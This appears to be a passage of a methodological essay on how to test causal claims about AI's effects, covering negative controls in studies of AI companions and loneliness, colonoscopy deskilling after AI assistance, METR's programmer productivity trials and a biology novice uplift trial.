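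The acne and headache estimates were about as large as the result for obesity, but they were imprecise. The 95% confidence intervals for their odds ratios were 0.91 to 2.89 and 0.93 to 2.33, so neither estimate is statistically significant. They don't establish that the method is unbiased or that its bias is as large as the obesity result. Cohen-Cole and Fletcher also used a different dataset, and teenagers who share a school may have more in common than adult friends in Framingham.

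Critics can also question whether friends have no effect on the three traits. Teenagers may copy each other's skin products or diet, and one person's complaint about a headache may make another more likely to report one. *A Review of Advancement on Influencing Factors of Acne* cites the acne result in its discussion of social influences on the condition. Height still seems the best control of the three. *Sex, Sport, IGF-1 and the Community Effect in Height Hypothesis* builds on social network research to propose that a person's community can affect how tall they grow, but the effect would have to be very quick to explain a correlation between teenage friends.

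In *Sensitivity Analysis for Contagion Effects in Social Networks*, VanderWeele (2011) calculated how much hidden similarity between friends would explain away each result. A little could explain away the results for acne, headaches and height. The results for obesity and smoking were much harder to explain away, while those for happiness and loneliness were less secure. Cohen-Cole and Fletcher had therefore shown that the method can produce false effects, but not that every effect it finds is false.

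Acne and height would be much worse controls in a study of AI companions than they were in studies of friendship. They worked there because friends share schools, neighbourhoods and family backgrounds, which may affect all these traits. The reasons a lonely person starts using Replika probably have little to do with their height. Finding that companion users are no taller or shorter than other people would therefore be almost no evidence about whether they were lonely before they started.

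### Potatoes and glasses

Orben and Przybylski (2019), in *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use*, used implausible causes for a different purpose. They analysed three surveys of more than 350,000 American and British teenagers in thousands of defensible ways, so that their results would not depend on one set of choices. Technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, a correlation of about −0.06.

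The negative association between technology use and well-being was small. In the same data, regularly eating potatoes had a nearly as negative association with well-being, and wearing glasses had a more negative one.

The comparison with glasses and potatoes is a benchmark rather than a strict negative control. The true effect of glasses may not be zero, since they might make some teenagers unhappy, for instance if classmates tease them. There is also little reason to think that the estimates for potatoes and technology are biased in the same way. Families who eat a lot of potatoes may be poorer, for example, whereas teenagers who spend hours online may be avoiding school. The comparison therefore shows only that an association of this size is common among things people don't usually worry about, and cannot show whether the association with technology is causal.

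A causal effect that small on average could still matter if it were concentrated in a few people. If technology had no effect on 95% of teenagers and lowered the well-being of the other 5% by a full standard deviation, the average would fall by only 0.05 standard deviations. This matters for AI companions because the most serious worries concern a small number of very attached users.

Gallup's survey would allow a similar comparison. Among young people with very high digital attachment, 42% reported marked loneliness, compared with 20% of those with low attachment, according to Век's *Исследование* (2026). The attachment measure combines time spent on a favourite platform, going online in bed at night and feeling lost without a phone, but does not measure AI use. If the gap in loneliness between companion users and others is much smaller than 22 percentage points, companion use is not an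 especially strong marker of loneliness compared with other digital habits. If the gap is as large, the researchers would still need to check how many companion users also have very high digital attachment.

### Loneliness before the app

The most useful negative control for studies of AI companions is loneliness measured before the companions were available. A researcher would take a survey that has followed the same people for years and ask them now whether they use AI for companionship. The analysis would then repeat the main study's comparison and adjustments, but with loneliness in, say, 2019 as the outcome instead of loneliness today. Understanding Society, a British household survey, has asked about loneliness since before 2019, so it mainly needs a good question about companions.

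Loneliness in 2019 meets the conditions for a valid control outcome better than acne or height would. An app that someone first opened in 2025 cannot have made them lonely in 2019, but shyness, poor health or living alone could have, and could also have led them to the app. Replika was already available in 2019, so the researcher should exclude the few people who were using it by then.

The test must use answers that people gave in 2019. If researchers instead asked people in 2026 to recall how they felt in 2019, those who were lonely in 2026 might remember the past as lonelier than it was, and the test would raise a false alarm. The test would suit adults better than the people in Gallup's sample, who were about 8 to 15 years old in 2019.

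If people who use AI companions today were already lonelier in 2019, the study fails the test. The most natural explanation is that lonely people seek out companions, in which case at least part of today's gap has a cause other than the app. Failing the test doesn't show that the app is harmless, and it doesn't by itself justify subtracting the 2019 gap from today's to estimate the app's effect.

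Suppose, for example, that people start using companions in 2025 because they are lonely at the time, and that the app has no effect on anyone. In 2025, these users score 5 points higher than other people on a loneliness scale. If scores correlate at 0.4 over six years and 0.7 over one year, and their spread stays the same, the expected gap is 0.4 × 5 = 2 points in 2019 and 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 points in 2026.

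The test correctly fails, because there is a gap of 2 points where there should be none. Subtracting that gap from the one in 2026 leaves 1.5 points, which looks like harm from the app. A researcher who instead compared 2026 with 2025 would see the gap shrink by 1.5 points and might conclude that the app had helped. Both answers are wrong, for the same reason that subtraction gave opposite answers about the flu vaccine. Adjusting for loneliness in 2025 works here only because the example assumes that nothing else led people to the app.

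Passing the test would be fairly weak evidence against selection bias. In the example, selection accounted for 5 points in 2025, but the test has to detect a gap of only 2 points. If a third of respondents use companions, as in Gallup's survey, and scores have a standard deviation of 12, a study of 300 people would detect that gap about 27% of the time, and a study of 1,000 about 70% of the time.

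Even a very large study could pass this test while its main result was badly confounded. People who were content in 2019 may since have lost a partner or moved to a city where they know nobody. Loneliness may also be the wrong trait to check. KEYT quotes a researcher, Rajesh, who found that loneliness barely predicts whether young people become dependent on AI. Feeling like a burden to others, being unable to be oneself and having no one to turn to were better predictors. If these feelings lead people to use AI companions and later make them lonely, users might have had ordinary loneliness scores in 2019 and high ones now even if the app had no effect.

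Repeating the test at several earlier dates would make it a pre-trend check. A gap that was already widening in the two years before people started using companions would suggest a recent change in their lives, while a gap stable since 2019 would suggest a lasting difference. Like the check of the support agents' earlier trends, this one would miss anything that changed just as use began, such as a separation in the month of the first conversation.

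Of the studies described here, the 12-month study comes closest to this test because it examined whether loneliness predicts later companionship with AI. But chatbots were already available when it started, so earlier use may have partly caused the loneliness that some participants first reported. Gallup surveyed people only once, so it has no earlier scores. The two randomised trials don't need the test for their main comparisons, although participants knew which activity they had been given, and their expectations could have affected their answers. The test matters most for the claim that heavy users are lonelier, which the trials have not settled. A trial that asked randomly chosen existing users to halve their hours would address that claim more directly than any negative control.

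## Doctors who lost their AI assistant: a before-and-after study of skill loss

In the best-known study of AI and skill loss, clinics switched AI on and off by date, so the doctors did not choose when to use it. Self-selection is therefore a minor problem, unlike in studies of companion apps, where people choose whether to use the app. But all the doctors got AI within three weeks of each other, so none of them can serve as a comparison for what would have happened without it.

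*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied colonoscopies at four centres in Poland. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI system marks suspicious spots on the screen. The standard measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

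The centres introduced AI between 25 November and 14 December 2021, and after that it was active on randomly chosen days. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in about the three months before the introduction and the three months after it, from 8 September 2021 to 9 March 2022. They excluded each centre's first 100 examinations after AI arrived. The 19 doctors, who had an average of 27.6 years' experience, examined 795 patients without AI before the introduction and 648 without AI after it.

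Their detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower (odds ratio 0.69, interval 0.53 to 0.89).

Lenharo's *Nature* news story *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) presents the result as evidence of how quickly AI can erode doctors' abilities. Budzyń and colleagues state in their discussion that AI reduced detection, but conclude only that it "might" do so. They also warn that they had no record of how long each inspection took, that the two groups of patients may have differed, and that other changes over time could have affected the doctors.

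### What else changed that winter

A before-and-after study without a comparison group uses the earlier period as its counterfactual, so its estimate includes the effect of everything else that changed between the periods. Budzyń and colleagues sensibly chose a short window to limit the effect of slow changes, but this meant comparing autumn with winter. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists season among the possible explanations for their result.

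A short window also does not protect a study against sudden events. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, between 18 and 37 days after the centres introduced AI. This freed capacity for the patients in the study, who had symptoms or other medical reasons for a colonoscopy. Their number rose from 795 before the centres introduced AI to 1,382 afterwards, counting examinations with and without AI.

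Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggested that the heavier workload may have left doctors tired or short of time. But these figures exclude screening examinations, which had stopped, so the doctors' total workload may have risen much less, or not at all.

The suspension is a bigger concern because it may have changed which patients the doctors saw. The centres took more people from their waiting lists, who may have had fewer adenomas to find. In Michigan Public's *Research suggests doctors might quickly become dependent on AI* (2025), the psychologist Johan Hulleman points to patients' ages as one possible difference. But age alone cannot explain the drop in detection. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones,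 so the share of older patients would have had to fall by about 29 percentage points to lower detection by 6 points. The median age fell only from 62 to 59, which might account for a point or so. The second period also had more men, which should have raised detection.

Differences that the centres did not record are harder to rule out. The reason for the examination is unknown for more than a third of patients. Among the rest, detection fell for every category of reason, but each category has too few patients for its fall to be statistically significant on its own.

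Hulleman and Osmani both doubt that doctors could lose a skill in three months they had built up over decades. That is a good objection to the claim that doctors lost ability, but not to the claim that their attention changed. Marcin Romańczyk, who led the study, told Michigan Public that doctors may be subconsciously waiting for the green box that marks a polyp. In a 2025 letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues suggest that doctors redirect their effort to other parts of the examination when AI reliably takes over one part. Either change could happen quickly and might also reverse quickly.

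### Earlier months and false dates

The main paper does not report monthly detection rates from before AI arrived. They could reveal a decline that was already under way, but three months of data are too few for a strong test. A steady fall of 2 points a month would be enough to produce the whole result, yet with about 265 examinations a month, comparing the first and last of those months would detect that fall only about 17% of the time. The test would need several years of records, and even then it would not detect the effect of the screening suspension, which began after AI arrived.

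The paper also does not report a test with a false introduction date. Comparing autumn with winter in an earlier year would show whether detection usually falls at that time, though the winter of 2020–21 would be a poor choice because of the pandemic. Again, this test would not reveal the effect of the suspension.

Screening was suspended until December 2022, so a better test would be to check whether detection without AI recovered after screening resumed. If a different mix of patients had caused the fall, detection should have risen again even though the doctors were still using AI. A recovery could also mean that the doctors had learned to work with AI without relying on it, so the researchers would need to check whether the mix of patients changed at the same time.

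### Centres that never had AI

Polish centres without AI would make a good placebo population, since they went through the same winter and the same suspension. If their detection rates also fell by about 6 points, AI would be an unlikely cause. Neither the study nor the authors' published reply to their critics includes such a comparison. The comparison centres would need to have done a similar amount of screening before the suspension, because a centre that did none would have gained no capacity from it and could show no fall in detection for that reason alone. The comparison would also miss changes specific to the four centres studied, such as the new ways of organising work that Osmani says often accompany new technology.

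*Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) shows how such a comparison works in American veterans' hospitals. It covers 42 facilities chosen at random to receive AI and 97 controls. The researchers gave each control facility a random "deployment" date so they could compare its results before and after that date, even though it didn't receive AI.

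Detection at the control facilities fell by 0.7 percentage points, from 51.8% to 51.1%. Even this small change is statistically significant with more than 227,000 examinations. Detection at the facilities with AI rose by 4.2 points, a gain of 4.9 points relative to the controls. A before-and-after comparison of the AI facilities alone would therefore have slightly understated the gain.

The small change at the control facilities does not mean that the Polish centres' rates would have been stable, because it is an average over 97 facilities in another country, with no suspension of screening. A more relevant check would draw four control facilities at random, compare their rates in the three months before and after a false date, and repeat this thousands of times. This would show how often the rate in a group that small falls by 6 points when nothing has happened. The confidence interval in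 the Polish study does not allow for changes that affect a whole centre at once, so it may be too narrow.

The veterans' study has no record of which examinations used AI, so it does not measure skill loss. But it does bear on a suggestion by Budzyń and colleagues that some randomised trials may have exaggerated AI's benefits, because doctors in those trials also used AI and may have become worse at working without it. Doctors at the veterans' control facilities did not have the devices, and the facilities with AI still had better results.

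### Control outcomes

The Polish study recorded several outcomes that could serve as negative controls, although it presents the first two in the table only as background. The figures are for examinations without AI.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate bowel preparation | 96.6% | 96.8% |
| Doctor did not reach the end of the colon | 0.5% (4 patients) | 1.2% (8 patients) |
| Advanced adenomas per examination | 0.062 | 0.063 |
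| Patients with cancer | 0.8% (6 patients) | 1.2% (8 patients) |

Patients prepare their bowels at home, so AI can hardly affect how well they do it. A fall in preparation quality would have suggested that the centres had changed their instructions or were seeing different patients. But the unchanged figure is almost no evidence against the main rival explanations, because people with few adenomas can prepare just as well as people with many, and a tired doctor does not make a patient's preparation worse.

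Failure to reach the end of the colon is a better test for rushed work. The failure rate more than doubled, but Budzyń and colleagues did not test the difference because there were only 12 cases, and the rise could easily be due to chance. Even a clear rise would be hard to interpret. The AI does not help steer the instrument, but Budzyń and colleagues think relying on it may make doctors less motivated and focused. If that carelessness extended to the rest of the examination, AI would have affected the control outcome too, and the test would give a false positive.

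Cancers and advanced adenomas are more useful for detecting a change in patients. They are usually larger or more abnormal than ordinary adenomas, so even a less attentive doctor should find most of them. If the later patients had been healthier, both should have become rarer. Neither became rarer, which counts slightly against that explanation. But the confidence interval for advanced adenomas allows for a rise or fall of about half, and a fall of only about a fifth would be enough to explain the main result. Doctors can also miss advanced adenomas, so this outcome is not a perfect control either.

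### The days when AI was on

The random assignment of days allows another check. After AI was introduced, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the 734 examinations with AI, compared with 22.4% of those without it and 28.4% before its introduction. Budzyń and colleagues cite a trial in which the same device raised detection by about 20% in relative terms. If the patients and the doctors' own searching had stayed the same, the rate with AI should have been about 34%.

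That is well above what the data allow, so either the device helped much less than in the trial or something lowered detection both on days with AI and on days without it. Healthier patients would have that effect, and so would doctors who had become less careful in their searches even with AI on, if the device made up only part of the loss. The check cannot separate these two explanations, but it counts against the idea that doctors did worse only on days without AI. If AI gives little or no benefit in everyday practice, as some studies have found, the remaining difference between 25.3% and 28.4% could be due to chance.

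### Later studies in Japan and Norway

The authors' reply, printed with van de Sande and colleagues' letter, calls the work "hypothesis-generating". The reply reports no new tests and asks for rigorous trials, with attention to control conditions and changes over time. Two later studies found no lasting loss of skill, but neither was a trial of this kind.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors at one Japanese centre for three years. The centre installed AI in half of its examination rooms, and the researchers analysed 4,712 patients, matched so that those examined with and without AI had similar recorded characteristics. Detection without AI did not decline, and it improved among doctors who were already good at finding adenomas when the study began. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls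 this reassuring but notes that the research team included developers of the AI system. Doctors could also have improved with practice over the three years, hiding a loss caused by AI.

The Japanese study also seems to fail a negative control test. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the study, points out that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the rooms without AI. The more likely reason is that sicker patients ended up in those rooms despite the matching. The letter suggests instead that AI distracts doctors from serious growths by drawing their attention to trivial ones, but a distracting box on the screen is unlikely to make a doctor overlook half of all invasive cancers. If sicker patients increasingly ended up in the rooms without AI over the three years, this could have kept detection there high while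 skills declined.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before AI and 27.2% after it was removed. The odds ratio was 0.93, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12, which rules out a fall of more than about 5 percentage points.

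The detection rate of the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% after its removal. Once Pedersen and colleagues accounted for which doctor did each examination, the odds of finding a polyp were almost the same before and after AI (odds ratio 1.03, interval 0.79 to 1.34). But three of these doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and the average examination in that phase was 17 months later than the average one in the first. Trainees normally improve over such a period, so the lack of improvement could hide some harm. Like the Polish study, the Norwegian one has no comparison group, but its likely bias is in AI's favour.

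Both results could also be correct. The Polish doctors still had AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using AI, which would fit a change in attention better than a loss of ability. The Norwegian measure also excludes polyps under 5 mm, and the adenomas the Polish doctors missed may have been small ones.

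The later evidence therefore makes a large and lasting loss of skill among experienced doctors less likely, but it does not settle whether doctors who regularly use AI do worse on days without it. *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of clinical skill loss only in the Polish study. Lenharo also describes a randomised trial by the AI company Anthropic, in which software engineers who used an AI assistant for a coding task scored 50% on a quiz about the task, compared with 67% for those who did not. Random assignment makes that comparison much more secure, but the trial tested whether people learn something new rather than whether experts lose what they already know.

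A trial of skill loss could choose at random which centres get AI, as the American veterans' hospitals did, then switch it off there on random days, as the Polish centres did. Comparing those days with the same days at centres that never had AI would remove the effects of season, screening policy and most other changes. Detecting a 6-point difference would take at least 830 examinations without AI in each group, and considerably more to allow for differences between centres.

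The veterans' hospitals can no longer easily run this trial with their original control group. Jason Dominitz told GI & Hepatology News (*AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*) that the network had decided to buy the devices for all its facilities, partly because of the study's results.

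## Randomised uplift trials with programmers and biology novices: checks that are still needed

A randomised trial avoids most of the doubts about the Polish colonoscopy study, which concern what else changed that winter, because both groups live through the same events. It also avoids self-selection, because only chance decides who gets AI. The confidence interval allows for chance imbalances between the groups.

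Randomisation protects a trial only at the moment of assignment. It does not prevent uneven dropout, secret AI use in the control group or later changes to the AI. Participants also know whether they have AI, which can affect how hard they try, and scorers who know which participants had AI may judge one group more generously.

Paskov and colleagues interviewed practitioners who discussed 16 studies, 15 of them randomised, with a median of 110 participants. One interviewee expected more cheating than in a drug trial, where patients in the control group can't easily get the drug. Rewarding good results makes a trial more realistic but also gives the control group a reason to cheat.

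Another interviewee noticed that a model had begun refusing requests it used to accept, although its name had not changed. If such an update reaches everyone in the AI group at once, the comparison with the control group is still fair, but the trial measures the effect of a changing product instead of a particular model. If it reaches only some participants, people in the same group receive different treatments.

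### A slowdown that programmers experienced as a speedup

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's first trial of AI and programming. It involved 16 experienced programmers and 246 tasks in large open-source projects, which the programmers had worked on for an average of five years. The programmers listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then decided at random, for each task, whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude models.

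Because the programmers defined the tasks before the random assignment, they could not make AI look productive by splitting the work into smaller pieces. The main analysis was

$$\log T_i = \alpha + \beta\,AI_i + \delta \log F_i + \varepsilon_i$$

where $T_i$ is the time task $i$ took, $AI_i$ is 1 if the programmer could use AI, and $F_i$ is the forecast time without AI. The forecast accounts for some tasks being harder than others. The percentage change in time due to AI is $e^\beta - 1$.

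Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The programmers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted cuts of 39% and 38%. The programmers were wrong even about the direction of the effect, which is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask workers to estimate their own gains, like Morikawa's in Japan.

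METR checked screen recordings and found that programmers had used AI in 3 of 54 recorded tasks where they were supposed to work without it. By the misclassification formula in the section on adopters, cheating at that rate would make a true slowdown of 20% look like 19%, so it hardly affects the estimate.

A bigger uncertainty is whether the programmers did the same amount of work in both conditions. With AI they wrote 47% more code relative to the forecast length of the task. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.16), and longer code is not necessarily better. Still, some of the extra time may have gone into doing more than the task required. But programmers who said AI had led them to expand their tasks were slowed down less than the others.

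### Programmers who would not work without AI

In August 2025 METR began a second trial with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. Returning programmers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. New programmers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considers these estimates unreliable. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had withheld some tasks from the study because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

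Holding back a task differs from abandoning it after random assignment, because a task that is never submitted is missing from both conditions. The comparison therefore remains fair for the submitted tasks, and a test of whether the two conditions contain similar tasks would pass. But the result no longer describes the programmer's normal work. Suppose AI saves 4% of the time on submitted tasks and 50% on those held back, and the held-back tasks would make up 30% of the programmer's working time without AI. The saving across all their work is then 0.7 × 4% + 0.3 × 50%, or about 18%.

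*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis of METR's data, reaches a similar figure using a different method. It estimates a speedup of 20% after adjusting for the selection of both tasks and programmers. The author deliberately chose values that favour a large speedup, so the estimate shows how much selection might matter and is not a best guess.

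Task selection had already affected the first trial to some extent. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls not submitting tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. He also left out large, open-ended tasks, although AI might have helped more with those. The 19% slowdown may therefore apply only to fairly small, well-defined tasks.

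Comparing submitted tasks with withheld ones would reveal this selection. METR could ask programmers to list everything they plan to do in the next month, with forecasts, before they choose what to submit. If they expect AI to save much more time on the withheld tasks, the estimate is probably too low. Forecasts in the first trial were far too optimistic on average, but they ranked tasks usefully, since programmers were not slowed down on the tasks where they had expected AI to save at least a third of their time. Forecasts could therefore reveal selection, but not the size of the resulting bias. METR could also search the projects' public records for completed tasks that a programmer never submitted, which would not depend on the programmer's cooperation.

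A more direct test would vary how often programmers have to work without AI. Someone who won't submit a task with a 50% chance of losing AI might submit it with a 10% chance. If the estimated speedup is larger among tasks submitted at 10%, programmers had been withholding the tasks where AI helps most. However, a 90/10 split needs about 2.8 times as many tasks as an even split for the same precision.

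METR already has a negative control for selection of programmers into the second trial, which is their results in the first. Whether someone joined the second trial cannot have affected how much AI slowed them down in the first. If the six who did not return had done better with AI than the ten who did, this would suggest the second trial lost the people who benefit most. With so few people, only a large difference would be detectable.

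Abandoning tasks after assignment is more damaging because it makes the two conditions differ. Some programmers in the second trial were less likely to finish tasks when they could not use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they gave up on the hardest ones, the remaining tasks without AI would be easier, and AI would look less helpful than it was.

METR is considering several other designs. Giving everyone fixed tasks would stop programmers from choosing what to submit, but the tasks would be less like their real work. Assigning each programmer to use AI for all tasks or none would also help with this selection problem, but it would probably drive away even more programmers who rely on AI, and it would make the estimate less precise. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more of them to take part.

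### Biology novices with and without language models

AI companies and governments worry that language models could help untrained people do dangerous laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, they worked alone on five harmless tasks that stood in for work with potential for misuse. Of the participants, 77 could use the internet and language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 could use only the internet.

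The main outcome was whether people completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four people with language models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) did. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with language models cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

The trial was this imprecise because the tasks were much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without language models and 40% with them. Given how few people succeeded, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the models didn't help.

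Secondary results suggest a modest benefit. People with language models succeeded more often in four of the five tasks and usually got further through the steps of each. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that language models raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4 (interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the planned one.

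One task showed a significant benefit, but only among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. Their success rate was 80% with language models and 63% without (p = 0.025). Among everyone in the trial, the rates were 69% and 55% (p = 0.059). The comparison of everyone is more trustworthy because the random assignment could have affected who kept attending. If language models kept some struggling participants from quitting, or led some able ones to lose interest, the people who stayed in the two groups would no longer be comparable.

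The organisers did far more than METR to keep the control group from using AI. Participants worked only during sessions, on laptops and phones that the study provided. The organisers blocked email, messaging and known AI tools, including the AI summaries in search engines. They also put the two groups in separate rooms and forbade studying at home. In an exit survey, four control participants admitted to using AI in no more than a quarter of their sessions.

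Some control participants may have used AI without admitting it. Some of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggest an amnesty after the trial, so that participants can admit this without penalty. But even if ten times the known number of people had used AI in a quarter of their sessions, that would be only about 13% of all control sessions. That much secret use would shrink a real effect slightly, and the small number of successes is a much bigger problem.

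The models also changed during the trial. OpenAI's GPT-5 became available to participants in early August, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 became available four days before the end. Everyone in the AI group got them at the same time, so the comparison remained fair. But the result applies to the mix of models available that summer, with some safety filters switched off. Current models are much more capable.

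### Uplift trials in system cards

AI companies also run their own uplift trials and describe them in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. Hong and colleagues write that earlier hands-on laboratory studies, including Anthropic's, were rare and were either short or had ten or fewer participants. Most other published studies tested people on written planning or finding information.

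*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices with and without language models on biology problems they could solve at a computer. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). That interval lies just above the one for the main outcome of the laboratory trial. Accuracy and completing a sequence of tasks are different measures, but chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap between the results. A company that tests only written work could therefore greatly overestimate how much its model helps in a laboratory.

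Readers of a system card often cannot tell which kind of study it describes. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees complained that the cards may not make clear whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they answered multiple-choice questions or wrote a detailed plan. Companies have a legitimate reason to withhold some details of dangerous tasks, but they could report how many people dropped out of each group, or whether scorers knew who had used AI, without helping anyone misuse biology.

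Hong and colleagues published their analysis plan and code, so outsiders can check much of their work. But the trial was not entirely independent of the AI industry. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, was one of the funders and had a representative on the advisory board. It commented on the trial's design but had no authority over it.

### Which checks the trials reported

The table lists the checks that the published account of each trial reports.

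| | METR, first trial | METR, second trial | Biology novices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance between the groups at the start | Yes | No | Yes |
| Dropout in each group | Partly | Described without counts | Yes |
| AI use by the control group | Yes, from recordings | No | Yes, from a survey |
| An outcome AI cannot affect | No | No | Not as a test, but the data include one |
| Sham AI | No | No | No |
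| Scorers who do not know the group | No | No | Yes |

A balance test compares the groups' characteristics before treatment. In a randomised trial, it mainly checks whether the assignment was really random. Hong and colleagues had better assurance of this than any balance test can give, because an independent statistician made the assignment using a public source of random numbers, and the organisers had registered in advance which numbers to use.

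The trial's balance tests found no significant differences, but participants answered the baseline surveys in the fifth session, after the trial had begun. The delay does not matter for age or education, but a few days with or without a language model might already have changed participants' confidence and opinions about AI. Surveying participants before assigning them to groups would have avoided this problem.

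In METR's first trial, programmers completed 136 tasks with AI and 110 without. A fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 10% of the time, so the split passes the usual test. But if programmers had abandoned a fifth of their no-AI tasks and none of their AI tasks, this test would have detected the problem only about 40% of the time.

Becker and colleagues also counted unfinished tasks. Programmers did not get to 7 tasks without AI and 6 with it, which is reassuring. The programmers deliberately dropped another 24, and the discussion of dropout gives their reasons but not how many of these tasks were in each condition. If all 24 had been tasks without AI, the two conditions would have started almost equal, with 141 and 142 tasks.

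The most common reason for dropping a task, in 11 of the 24 cases, was that it proved too hard. If programmers gave up on hard tasks more readily when they had no AI, the remaining comparison would make work with AI look slower than it was. Adjusting for the programmers' forecasts corrects only for the difficulty they foresaw. The programmers said that AI had nothing to do with their decisions, and METR's review of the tasks supported this, so this is more a gap in the evidence than a likely explanation of the slowdown. Counting the dropped tasks in each condition would largely close that gap.

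In the biology trial, 12 people in the control group and 13 in the AI group left early or missed too many sessions. Although these numbers are similar, different kinds of people may have left each group. Hong and colleagues could help check this by comparing the groups' scores on a non-verbal reasoning test that 127 participants took at the end of the trial. Eight weeks with a chatbot should hardly affect these scores, but losing the ablest people from one group would lower that group's average.

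The average test score was 114.4 in the AI group and 115.5 in the control group. If about half of those tested came from each group, the confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly −5.5 to 3.3 points. A large difference in ability between the groups is therefore unlikely among those who stayed, but they could still differ in other traits, such as patience.

### Tasks that AI cannot help with

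The reasoning test served as an unplanned negative control outcome. *Negative Controls to Detect Selection Bias and Measurement Bias in Epidemiologic Studies* (Arnold and colleagues, 2016) explains how to use such controls. In a JAMA article the same year, the epidemiologists Arnold and Ercumen argued for using them deliberately in randomised trials.

A failed negative control is easier to interpret in a randomised trial than in the flu studies. Random assignment removes confounding, so a failure that isn't due to chance must come from something that happened after assignment, such as dropout or biased measurement. *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes* notes that this holds only if the analysis keeps everyone in the group they were assigned to. Confounding can return when researchers analyse only the people who followed the rules, as in the biology trial's comparison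 of people with good attendance.

If the control outcome is meant to detect biased scoring, the same people should score it and the main outcome by the same method. *Negative controls for bias detection within exposure-anchored self-controlled designs* adds that the two outcomes should be measured at the same time if the bias may change over time. For example, measuring the control outcome in the first week would not reveal that the control group had become discouraged by the eighth.

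The most obvious measurement problem in METR's trials is that programmers reported their own times. Someone who believes AI saves time might unconsciously round down the hours they spent on tasks where AI was allowed. To test for this, METR could add the same short chore to every task, such as filling in a form, and ban AI for the chore in both conditions. A computer would time the chore, and programmers would also report how long it took. If they reported less time for the chore on tasks where AI was allowed, but the computer recorded no difference, their other reports would be suspect too.

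METR compared the times programmers reported with the length of their screen recordings. For tasks with recordings, the slowdown was 24% by the programmers' reports and 25% by recording length, so biased reporting is unlikely to explain the result. But recordings would not show whether programmers worked less hard in one of the conditions.

The biology trial began with a basic exercise in handling equipment. This exercise would have been a bad negative control, even though it depends heavily on manual skill, because the language models may well have given useful advice on technique. Similar proportions of both groups eventually passed, but the median participant with language models passed after 2.0 days, compared with 3.1 days for the others. A better control would be a manual exercise with full written instructions for everyone and all devices put away. If the AI group still did better,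 the likely cause would be a difference in motivation or in who was still taking part.

### Sham AI and expectations

In a drug trial, an inert pill shows how much patients improve because they expect to. *Negative control outcomes* (Wonder, 2016), an extract from Arnold and Ercumen's article, calls this a negative control treatment because it omits the active ingredient and keeps everything else the same. With only two groups, most uplift trials cannot measure the effect of expectation in this way, because participants can see whether they have an AI assistant.

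A sham AI would be the closest equivalent to a placebo. A third group would get what looks like an advanced assistant but only returns passages from ordinary web pages. Suppose 50% of the control group, 54% of the sham group and 62% of the AI group solve a problem. If people trust the sham as much as the real AI, expectations account for 4 percentage points of the uplift and the AI's answers account for the other 8.

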